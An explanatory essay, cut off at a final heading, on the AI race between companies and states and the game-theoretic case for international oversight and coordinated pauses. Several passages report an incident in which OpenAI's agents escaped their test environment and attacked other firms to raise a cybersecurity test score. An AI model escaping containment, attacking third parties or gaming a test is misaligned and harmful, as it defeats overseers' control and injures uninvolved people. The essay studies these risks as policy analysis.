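# The AI race as an argument for international oversight

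## What is the AI race, and what is the argument for overseeing it?

The AI race is the competition among companies and states to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Each speeds up because it expects the others to. The leading competitors, called frontier developers, are companies or state projects whose AI systems are among the most capable yet built. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the best-known American ones. Building and running such systems takes chips, data centres and electricity, together called compute, in quantities that few companies and even fewer countries can afford.

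Many people who work for these developers say they would move more slowly if their rivals agreed to do the same. This has led to an argument for an international oversight body, an organisation that sets, monitors or enforces rules on AI development, because no competitor would fall behind by slowing down if all of them had to do so at once.

### Two contests

AI companies compete for customers, capital and staff, and success in one tends to bring success in the others. The developer with the best model attracts customers. Current and expected revenue attracts investors, whose money pays for compute and for the researchers who build the next model. A developer that falls behind tends to lose customers and investors, which makes it harder to catch up. Many people who do not work in AI also have money at stake. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety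 slowdown* (2026), roughly 40% of the stock market depends on AI, and a record third of American wealth is in those same shares.

In the AI race, states, chiefly the United States and China, compete for economic and military advantage. In September 2026, President Trump responded to the question of whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation by saying that the US was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Chen (2026) recounted the exchange in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, written for the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Two days later, US House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Qi (2026) quoted Johnson in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, in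 the same newspaper, where Chinese experts interpreted both sides of the American debate as ways of containing China.

Johnson's remark shows one way that competition between states can intensify competition between companies. Officials who measure national strength by what their companies can build have a reason to leave those companies alone, and companies that nobody restrains keep racing one another. Companies can also intensify competition between states. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found security flaws that went unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios reported that the news prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. Any foreign government could see that such a model might be used against its networks. Both American companies and American officials can answer a call for restraint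 by pointing to China.

Describing the AI race as a single contest between two countries is probably too simple, though. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's policy priorities. If that is right, a limit on the most capable systems would affect the two countries differently, which complicates any bargain between them.

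Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, has raised the stakes in both contests. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark) reported that the company's AI, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. People still chose most of the goals, and the paper said that an AI able to design its own successor without help did not yet exist. But if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead can grow by itself, and a competitor that pauses risks losing more than a few months.

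### How it differs from an arms race

In the ordinary sense, an arms race is a competition between states for superior armed forces. Germany's rapid naval expansion from 1897 alarmed Britain, and both countries spent heavily on battleships until war began in 1914. Political scientists explain many such cases by the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. After the First World War, the victors began a naval race among themselves, which the Washington Naval Treaty temporarily halted by limiting all their fleets.

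The AI race also contains a security dilemma. To protect its lead, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Those restrictions give China a reason to build a chip industry that no foreign government can shut down. But the AI race differs from the race to build battleships in ways that matter for oversight.

Governments ordered the battleships, whereas private firms lead the AI race and set most of its pace. States can still intervene. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and how OpenAI delayed the full release of one of its own after officials had looked at its capabilities. But companies had started these projects for their own reasons, so governments that reached an agreement would have to apply it to firms.

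AI is also mostly a civilian product. A model that finds holes in an enemy's software can also find them in a hospital's, so that the hospital can close them, and the same model may draft letters. Negotiators therefore cannot easily ban its use as a weapon while keeping its civilian uses. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, draws a related contrast with nuclear energy, which involves well-defined processes and specific materials, largely controlled by states, whereas AI's most powerful capabilities are spread across industry and governments.

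Unlike a battleship, which threatened the other side's sailors, an advanced AI system may also endanger its own developer by doing things the developer never wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of the closed system in which the company was testing them, got onto the internet and attacked at least two other firms to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its own model training, Axios reported. A worse accident could cause what people in the field call shared harm, which is damage to the developer's rivals and the public as well as to the developer. Rivals who believe this have a motive for mutual restraint that the admirals of 1910 mostly lacked.

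Companies that recognize the danger may still not act on it. In a race to the bottom, competitors lower their safety standards in turn so as not to fall behind. Suppose two companies each test a new model for eight weeks before release. One cuts its testing to four weeks and launches first. The other may still think eight weeks is right, but it now loses customers with every extra week of testing, so it cuts to three, even though neither company has changed its mind about the danger.

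### The argument in five steps

The case for oversight takes these materials and builds on them as follows.

1. **Competition raises risk.** A developer that fears losing its place spends less time on safety, and releases sooner, than it otherwise would.
2. **The competitors would prefer joint restraint.** Each would accept a slower pace if the others kept to it, since any one developer's disaster could hurt them all.
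3. **None can safely hold back alone.** A developer that slows by itself gives up customers, investors and influence, and the danger remains, because a less careful rival takes the lead.
4. **An outside body could make restraint joint.** It could set a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor at the same time, and check that each of them is keeping it.
5. **A multilateral body could also bring in further countries.** Otherwise a developer might escape the rule by moving to a country that had never accepted it. Countries outside the race also bear some of its risks, and have so far had little say.

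Axios compared the competitors' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting no matter what the other does, but if both defect, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Formal models of AI racing refine the comparison.

Every step is open to doubt, and later sections test each in turn. Customers may punish a careless developer, in which case competition would push towards safety. Executives who say they would welcome a joint slowdown may say so because they lose nothing by saying it. A company with a long lead might be able to slow down alone. One could also accept the first three steps and reject the fourth, because an international organisation may be unable to supply a joint solution even if the problem needs one. The fifth step is a further claim, since a treaty between Washington and Beijing alone could satisfy the other four. Whether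 such a treaty would last is a separate question.

### Who has made the argument

An early version of the argument reached a wide public on 22 March 2023 in *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with large-scale risks. More than 31,000 people signed the letter, which described AI labs as locked in an "out-of-control race" and called on all of them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly.

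No pause followed. Six months later Max Tegmark, the physicist who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept working because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". This is weak evidence for the third step, because executives would also have ignored the letter if they had thought the next models harmless, and an organiser's account of why his appeal failed cannot rule that out.

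The argument entered the United Nations through the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts from 33 countries whom the Secretary-General convened in October 2023, according to the United Nations. In their final report of September 2024, they wrote that AI governance must be global to avert "AI arms races" or a "race to the bottom" on safety and rights. They also gave figures for the fifth step, based on participation in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries were parties to all of the initiatives: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not one of these countries, and 118 countries were parties to none of the initiatives.

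Yet the advisory body did not recommend a new agency. Its members had concluded from their consultations that nobody had so far made the case for one with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that member states had little appetite for an expensive organisation. They proposed lighter arrangements, including a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, both of which the UN has since set up. They added that a stronger institution might become necessary if the risks grew more serious and more concentrated. The possible thresholds they listed included the prospect of AI systems that people could not control or contain, and the deployment of systems that nobody could trace back to a human, company or state. The first of these may seem closer in late 2026 than it did in 2024.

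By then frontier developers had begun to make the case themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Favaro and Clark wrote that one lab could pause at once, but that this would accomplish much less than a coordinated pause because it would mainly change who was in front. For a meaningful pause, several well-resourced labs in more than one country would need to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to decide what would trigger and end the pause, and settle disputes. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if such a system existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

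*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July 2026, is the broadest statement from inside the industry. Its signatories are employees of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that 1,134 people had signed on the first day and that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text as companies. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied that day's list and counted 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. By early August the total had reached 1,324, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison.

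Their reasoning is short. The leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress, but there is "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Industry, government and society may therefore need "the option to buy time", so that they can address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Each company and each country, however, is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, and the world lacks the means to pace the whole frontier on purpose. (Pacing, in this debate, means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.)

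The signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governmental tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask any company to slow down now, propose an organisation, mention the United Nations or say what rate of progress would be too fast. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later. The statement therefore supports the third step and, to a lesser extent, the first two. It leaves the fourth as a research project and does not address the fifth.

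The signatories make different points in their personal comments below the text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, valued the statement for establishing common knowledge and hoped that labs would start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

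Qi reported that in September Amodei called on AI companies to slow the advance of AI, and that Altman and Elon Musk voiced similar views. By mid-September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

Some commentators doubt the companies' sincerity. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that Anthropic's June appeal was not "a genuine call to slow down". *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for a share offering only days before the appeal, at a valuation near $1 trillion. Qi saw Amodei's September letter as an attempt to protect the American lead.

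Suspicion about executives' motives matters only to the second step of the argument, since the first and third could hold even if every executive were cynical. A company that wants rules mainly because they would slow its rivals will favour them in the abstract and fight them once they constrain it. Anthropic's conditional promise cannot settle the question either way, because nobody can hold the company to it until there is a way to show that the other companies have slowed down.

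## Why would developers who fear the same disaster still hurry?

Two developers can fear the same disaster, know that hurrying makes it more likely, and still hurry. A small game with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

Labs A and B are racing to build a very capable AI system. The winner gets a prize worth 100 and the loser gets nothing. A disaster at either lab leaves both with nothing. Each lab has to choose, without knowing what the other will do, whether to be careful or to hurry. If they go at the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a lab that hurries alone has an 80% chance. The chance of disaster is 5% if both are careful, 15% if one hurries and 25% if both do.

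A lab's expected payoff is the prize multiplied by its chance of winning and by the chance that no disaster happens. If both labs are careful, each can expect 100 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5. If only one hurries, it can expect 100 × 0.8 × 0.85 = 68, and its careful rival can expect 100 × 0.2 × 0.85 = 17. If both hurry, each can expect 100 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
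| **A is careful** | 47.5 each | A 17, B 68 |
| **A hurries** | A 68, B 17 | 37.5 each |

A cannot tell what B will do, but A does better by hurrying either way. If B is careful, A gets 68 by hurrying and 47.5 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets 37.5 by hurrying and 17 by being careful. B faces the same numbers, so both hurry. Each ends up with 10 less than if both had been careful, and the chance of disaster is five times as high.

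That outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no lab gains by changing only its own choice. If one lab slowed down alone, its payoff would fall from 37.5 to 17. Promises do not help much either, because a lab that believed its rival's promise to be careful would still gain by hurrying.

### The prize and the shared harm

Labs in the game hurry for two reasons, which call for different remedies. Hurrying improves a lab's chance of winning the prize, and the lab bears only part of the added danger. Suppose both labs are careful and A then decides to hurry. A gains 25.5 from its better chance of winning and loses 5 from the extra danger, so its payoff rises by 20.5. B loses 30.5, of which 25.5 comes from its worse chance of winning and 5 from the extra danger. Together the labs are 10 worse off, but A bears only half of that loss, and neither lab's payoff includes any damage to the public.

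In this game, the prize alone is enough to keep the race going. If speed had no effect on who won, A would lose 5 by hurrying and gain nothing, so both labs would be careful. If speed still mattered but A had to compensate B for the extra danger, A would still come out 15.5 ahead by hurrying, so it would hurry.

Shared harm plays a larger part in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), in which the economist Li Gan models three labs deciding how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. The labs hurry because they are competing for a prize and because income is worth more the earlier it arrives. Racing labs spend 50% of their compute on this research. They would spend 0.33% if there were no contest for the prize, and 3.1% if they still competed but each lab bore in full the danger its own research adds. The 50% rate depends on both the contest and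 the shared harm, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates gives every private reason for speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to that danger. These percentages are not measurements. Gan assumed the 50% and chose the strength of the contest to produce it, in a scenario where full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

### How dangerous does hurrying have to be?

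A lab that hurries alone has an expected payoff of 80 multiplied by the probability that no disaster happens. If the chance of disaster is above about 41%, this payoff is lower than the 47.5 the lab could expect by being careful, so a lab does better to be careful when others are.

Being careful is still not the best reply to a rival that hurries. At 41%, a careful lab with a hurrying rival can expect only about 12, and it does better to hurry too unless the chance of disaster if both hurry is above about 76%. So there are two equilibria, one in which both labs are careful and one in which both hurry, and each lab's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and a hunter who doubts the others goes after a rabbit.

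*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, argues that the real race may already be a stag hunt, in which each lab does best to be cautious if the other is. The two-lab game treats a disaster as no worse than losing, which seems wrong if the disaster could kill everyone. The essay compares building superintelligence with not building it at all. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a lab does best to match its rival's caution once the chance of disaster passes 10%. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10% or more. Executives who believe their own estimates might then be willing to stop if they were only assured that their rivals would stop too.

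The two-lab game can also include an extra loss to each lab from a disaster, on top of the lost prize, with the original odds unchanged. Whatever the rival does, hurrying raises the chance of disaster by ten percentage points and gains a lab 20.5 before the extra loss is counted. Once that loss exceeds 205, about twice the prize, both labs do best to be careful. Almost anyone would put the end of humanity at more than twice the value of a commercial victory, so this version of the game doesn't explain why labs would race.

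One answer is that labs rarely face such a large increase in danger at once. If hurrying added one point of danger instead of ten, and still raised a lab's chance of winning to 80%, a disaster would have to be nearly 28 times as bad as the prize is good before caution became the better choice. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, the economist Mattias Polborn (2025) models this kind of trade-off. Each competitor chooses how tightly to restrain its technology. Looser restraint makes the technology stronger, but past some unknown point it causes a catastrophe for everyone, so the danger to all depends on the least restrained competitor. If a slight edge nearly always decides the contest, everyone ends up with no restraint, even if they value victory at a tiny fraction of the harm the catastrophe would do them. Each small loosening looks worth the risk, and once one competitor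 has abandoned restraint, the others' caution no longer makes anyone safer.

Polborn cites Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. When Compton first heard that a bomb might set the oceans or the air alight, he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any chance of that. He later settled on a limit of about three in a million, and the project went ahead when the calculated risk was slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy".

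### A race between teams of different skill

The labs in the game are identical and have only two choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, which drops both simplifications.

1. Each team has some level of skill, which chance places anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
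3. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins and builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
5. A safe success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility towards the winner. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

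Precautions can lower a team's score by at most one point, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, a mediocre team can win by skipping precautions.

In the simplest case, no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. Suppose there are *n* teams and one considers trimming its precautions slightly. For each unit it trims, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case trimming makes its AI more dangerous. The teams stop trimming when the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*). Doubling the hostility or the number of teams halves the level of safety, as long as the formula gives a figure below 1.

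If each team knows its own skill but not its rivals', the more skilled teams take more precautions, because they can do so and still have a good chance of winning. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the second team. A leader with a rival close behind drops nearly all of its precautions. The published formulas for the three cases give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2.

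| | No team knows any skill level | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full hostility (*e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half hostility (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full hostility (*e* = 1) | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More hostility between teams makes the race more dangerous or leaves the risk unchanged. Adding teams usually does the same, but it can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. At μ = 10, for example, the risk of disaster is about 1.3% with two fully hostile teams and about 0.5% with five. Only unskilled teams cut corners in that case, and an unskilled team is unlikely to beat four others.

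To the researchers' surprise, the race is always safest when developers know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Compared with knowing only their own, knowing their rivals' as well adds danger when hostility is high, but can reduce it when hostility and μ are both low. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to total ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which route would work. Developers today know far more about what they can achieve with compute and effort, which on this model makes the race more dangerous.

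The history of the atomic bomb partly supports the result about hostility. American officials pressed on despite fears that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere because they thought Germany might build one first, and they would presumably have been less worried about a British bomb. But the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, so fear of a rival cannot have been the only reason.

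### What rivals know about each other

In the Armstrong model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A race is decisive in this model if a small lead in performance brings a much better chance of winning. If the race is a coin toss, nobody gains anything by cutting corners. If the better performer always wins, the model becomes the Armstrong model. Between these extremes, more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

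Luck also affects whether it is safer for rivals to know who is ahead. When rivals learn that they are far apart, they tend to take more care, because the leader has room to be cautious and the laggard sees that recklessness will not close the gap. But if they learn that they are level, they cut corners drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect is stronger only in highly decisive races, so in other races open knowledge of who is ahead is safer than secrecy. In their main example, the two effects are equal when a competitor level with its rival could raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 65% by giving up a tenth of full safety.

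Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as a technology nears completion and people grow surer of what will work. In 2023 they could cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. If the leading companies are as close to automating AI research as they believe, the AI race has probably become more decisive since then. An overseer who learned exactly where each developer stood would have to think hard before publishing that information.

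They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If a losing side's tests can go wrong too, everyone takes less care, because each side's precautions protect it only in part. The revised assumption seems closer to the facts about AI, since OpenAI's agents attacked other firms in July 2026, before anyone had won the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical evidence is weaker than their mathematics. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Soviet boasting encouraged this belief, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case in which secrecy made a country that was thought to be behind act recklessly. But they use only one case for each of the four combinations of open or secret information and a large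 or small gap, so there is nothing to compare each case with. The missile case also concerns how many missiles a country built, which is a poor guide to how carefully it built them.

### More developers or fewer?

If more competitors mean more danger, a government might do better to merge AI companies than to break them up. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied the effect of splitting the same total resources among more firms, each of which divides its share between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) They found that with more firms, more of the total goes into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

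When more than a critical number of firms compete, reaching AGI is on average bad for them, but they still race for it. Wioletta Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

The two-lab game can show the same thing. Suppose a disaster means each lab loses 180 in addition to the prize. If both labs hurry, each has an expected payoff of −7.5, and both would be better off if neither had started. But a lab that switched to being careful while its rival hurried would do worse, with an expected payoff of −10. This may explain why some executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions to build the technology. It also weakens the case for assuming that a firm is insincere because it is self-interested. A firm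 in this position would benefit from a common rule, so it has good reason to mean it when it asks for one.

In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous when there are more firms than the critical number, but safer when there are fewer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Limiting compute could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms.

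Other models differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. In Polborn's earlier model, a race between two rivals can be the worst case, because in a larger field a little extra recklessness is less likely to change who wins. Gan found that the total danger rose as the number of labs went from one to five, even in a version where each lab might spend less on research as others joined. Much of the difference comes from the assumptions about newcomers. In Polborn's model, a newcomer adds no danger unless it is the most reckless of all. Gan's model is more realistic for new AI companies, because each one brings its own compute and can cause its own disaster.

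The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, although a few large firms still dominate the market. Most of the 47 are probably too far behind to affect how the leading firms treat safety.

### Does safety cost speed?

Nearly all these models assume that careful developers are slower. Some safety work does take time and uses chips that could otherwise train a stronger model. But a developer known for carelessness can also lose customers. In the two-lab game, a lab gains from hurrying only if doing so raises its chance of winning from 50% to at least 56%. If careless labs lost enough business to keep their chance below 56%, both labs would be careful without outside help.

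*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of their own failures. AI developers may come to bear more of theirs. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, points out that how much safety customers demand may depend on how AI firms choose to make money. Customers can also more easily punish faults they notice, such as wrong answers, than a small risk of a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

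The assumption that going slower makes AI safer can also fail. In Gan's model, delay helps only because researchers learn how to make AI safer in the meantime. If they learned nothing, a slower race would mean more months of exposure to dangerous systems. More safety work also leads labs to go faster, which offsets part of the benefit. When Gan raised every lab's safety work from 5% to 25% of compute, the labs raised capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still fell, from 75% to 54%.

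### Does the winner take most of the gain?

In the two-lab game, the winner gets all 100. If the winner instead got less than about 60 and the loser got the rest, each lab would do best to be careful whatever the other did, and the dilemma would disappear. Whether real labs face this dilemma therefore depends largely on how much more the winner would get than the loser.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, list several advantages of being first. Early users supply data that improves the model, customers find it hard to switch once an AI system has adapted to their habits, and a lab with the best model can use it to build the next one. But the OECD reports that leading firms are still under heavy pressure, and better models keep appearing at lower prices. *Against Racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper, questions whether even a country that won the race could completely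 dominate the losers.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the Armstrong model so that a disaster can be worse than defeat. The size of the winner's advantage matters here too. The smaller it is, the less severe a disaster has to be for two countries to each choose to pause if the other does. Racing is hardest to avoid when the two are almost level. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but readers can check the mathematics.

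Developers could in principle agree to shrink the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a 2021 paper, applied the Armstrong model to firms that promise in advance to share the winnings. If no clear leader has emerged, such a promise can in theory bring full safety and leave every firm better off, though someone would still have to make the winner keep it.

All these models except Choi and colleagues' also assume that a firm gains only safety by waiting. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first, and a firm that waits can learn from what happens to its rival. If being first is worth a lot and the danger is moderate, both may release too early. If the danger is greater, each may wait for the other to take the risk, and if it is greater still, neither releases early. But firms in this model can withdraw a system that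 turns out to be unsafe, and a firm couldn't learn much from watching its rival cause an irreversible disaster.

In most of these models, competitors also choose only once. Real developers watch one another for years. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that two firms that can respond to each other can sometimes keep to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

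## Can rivals hold back without an outside authority?

The third step of the argument for oversight is that no developer can safely slow down alone. But if one developer slows first, its rivals may notice and follow. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange. If self-interest were enough to make developers keep such an agreement, nobody would need to enforce it, and the third step would fail.

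### Racing and pacing

In a later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can see each other's progress and respond to it.

1. At every moment each firm chooses a speed, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is the total of its progress so far.
2. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed, *g*, which is slower than full speed. Neither firm can change it.
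3. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it there is a hazard, the yearly rate at which disaster strikes if it has not struck yet. The hazard never falls, and may grow, as the firm gets further above the threshold.
4. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
5. Until then, a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate, β. If both advance together, both profits grow at α − β.

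Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while a firm that is ahead may go slightly above the threshold but then stops until its rival or the threshold catches up. If both firms are level on the threshold, they advance exactly as fast as the threshold does.

Suppose the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race, safety advances at half of full speed, and firms discount future profits at 15% a year. If both firms pace, their profits grow by 5% a year, and each firm is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times its current yearly profit. If both race, their profits may end at any time, and each firm is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + hazard) times its current yearly profit. Pacing is therefore better for both if the hazard is above 5% a year.

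This comparison shows only what the firms would choose if they had to choose together. Fudenberg and Koh also looked for equilibria, in which each firm chooses for itself, and found two cutoffs. Pacing is an equilibrium if the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is the same 5%. Racing is an equilibrium if the hazard is at most (1 − *g*)α. This second cutoff depends on α itself. If α is 30% and β is 20%, for example, it is 15%.

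| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which strategy is an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 10% | 10 | 6.7 | Either |
| 20% | 10 | 4 | Pacing only |

Both cutoffs depend on how the lost growth compares with the danger. When the firms slow down together, each gives up 5 points of growth a year. A leader that slows down while its rival races gives up 15 points, because it loses half of its own 30% growth and its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. If the hazard is above the cutoff for slowing down alone, even a leader whose rival will never slow down gains by spending some time at the threshold, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

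Between the cutoffs, the firms are in a stag hunt, in which each does best to match its rival. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. They can sustain it, however, if each keeps to the safe pace as long as the other does, and both race from then on if either departs from it. This threat is credible because racing is also an equilibrium in this region.

The firms and the public differ on how much risk is acceptable, because the firms count only their own lost profits. Even when the chance of a disaster is 4% a year, or about 33% over ten years, these firms would rather race than sign a binding agreement to slow down.

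Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed instead of half, they would fall to 2% and 6%. Faster profit growth raises them. If profits grew by 40% a year when both firms raced, the lower cutoff would be 20% instead of 5%. (The discount rate would also have to be above 40%, or the profits would have infinite value.) Using the model to find how dangerous AI has to be before companies restrain themselves therefore requires estimates of these growth rates. The present race also doesn't show which region the companies are in, since they would behave the same way if the hazard were low or if they were stuck in the worse equilibrium of the middle region.

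Restraint also becomes harder if it starts late, because systems already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause. With a hazard of 10% a year, two evenly matched firms in the example would pause only if safety could catch up within about 3.2 years. If safety needed longer, they would do better to keep racing and take the profits while they lasted.

### If the rival will launch anyway

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. It models the end of a race between two states, when either could deploy an AGI. David Tan, a finance researcher, first circulated the model in December 2025.

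Suppose an AGI costs 10 to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it is worth 50 to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other. If it isn't, each state loses 200. The state that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −10. If its rival deploys first instead, it can expect −0.2 × 200 = −40. So it deploys, even though it expects to lose by doing so.

If each state loses 2,000 in the disaster instead, a state expects −370 if it deploys first and −400 if it follows. Deploying first is still better by 30, because a state suffers the larger loss whether it leads or follows. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which a state deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if no state had deployed. In the example, it runs from 12.5 to 62.5 with the smaller disaster and from 12.5 to 512.5 with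 the larger one.

Fear can even speed up the race if each state trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 70% chance. Its advantage from deploying first then rises from 30 to 50 if the possible disaster is the smaller one, and to 230 if it is the larger one. Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race by itself. OpenAI did pause its training after its agents' attacks in July 2026, but one company's pause is weak evidence of what two states would do at the end of a race.

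The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. Suppose instead that if one state held back, there was some chance its rival would too, leaving both at zero. Holding back would then be the better choice if that chance were above 75% with the smaller disaster, or above 7.5% with the larger one. Once restraint can be mutual, a worse disaster makes it more attractive. Tan describes nuclear deterrence in similar terms. A country that does not strike first may avoid the war altogether, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

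*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also concludes that states will race, but for a different reason. In its model, each state's payoff is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses while its rival continues always loses by this measure. The risk of a disaster can't change this result because the payoff leaves disasters out. The model therefore describes officials who think only about being ahead, and it doesn't show that officials who also feared a disaster would race.

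### A moratorium out of self-interest

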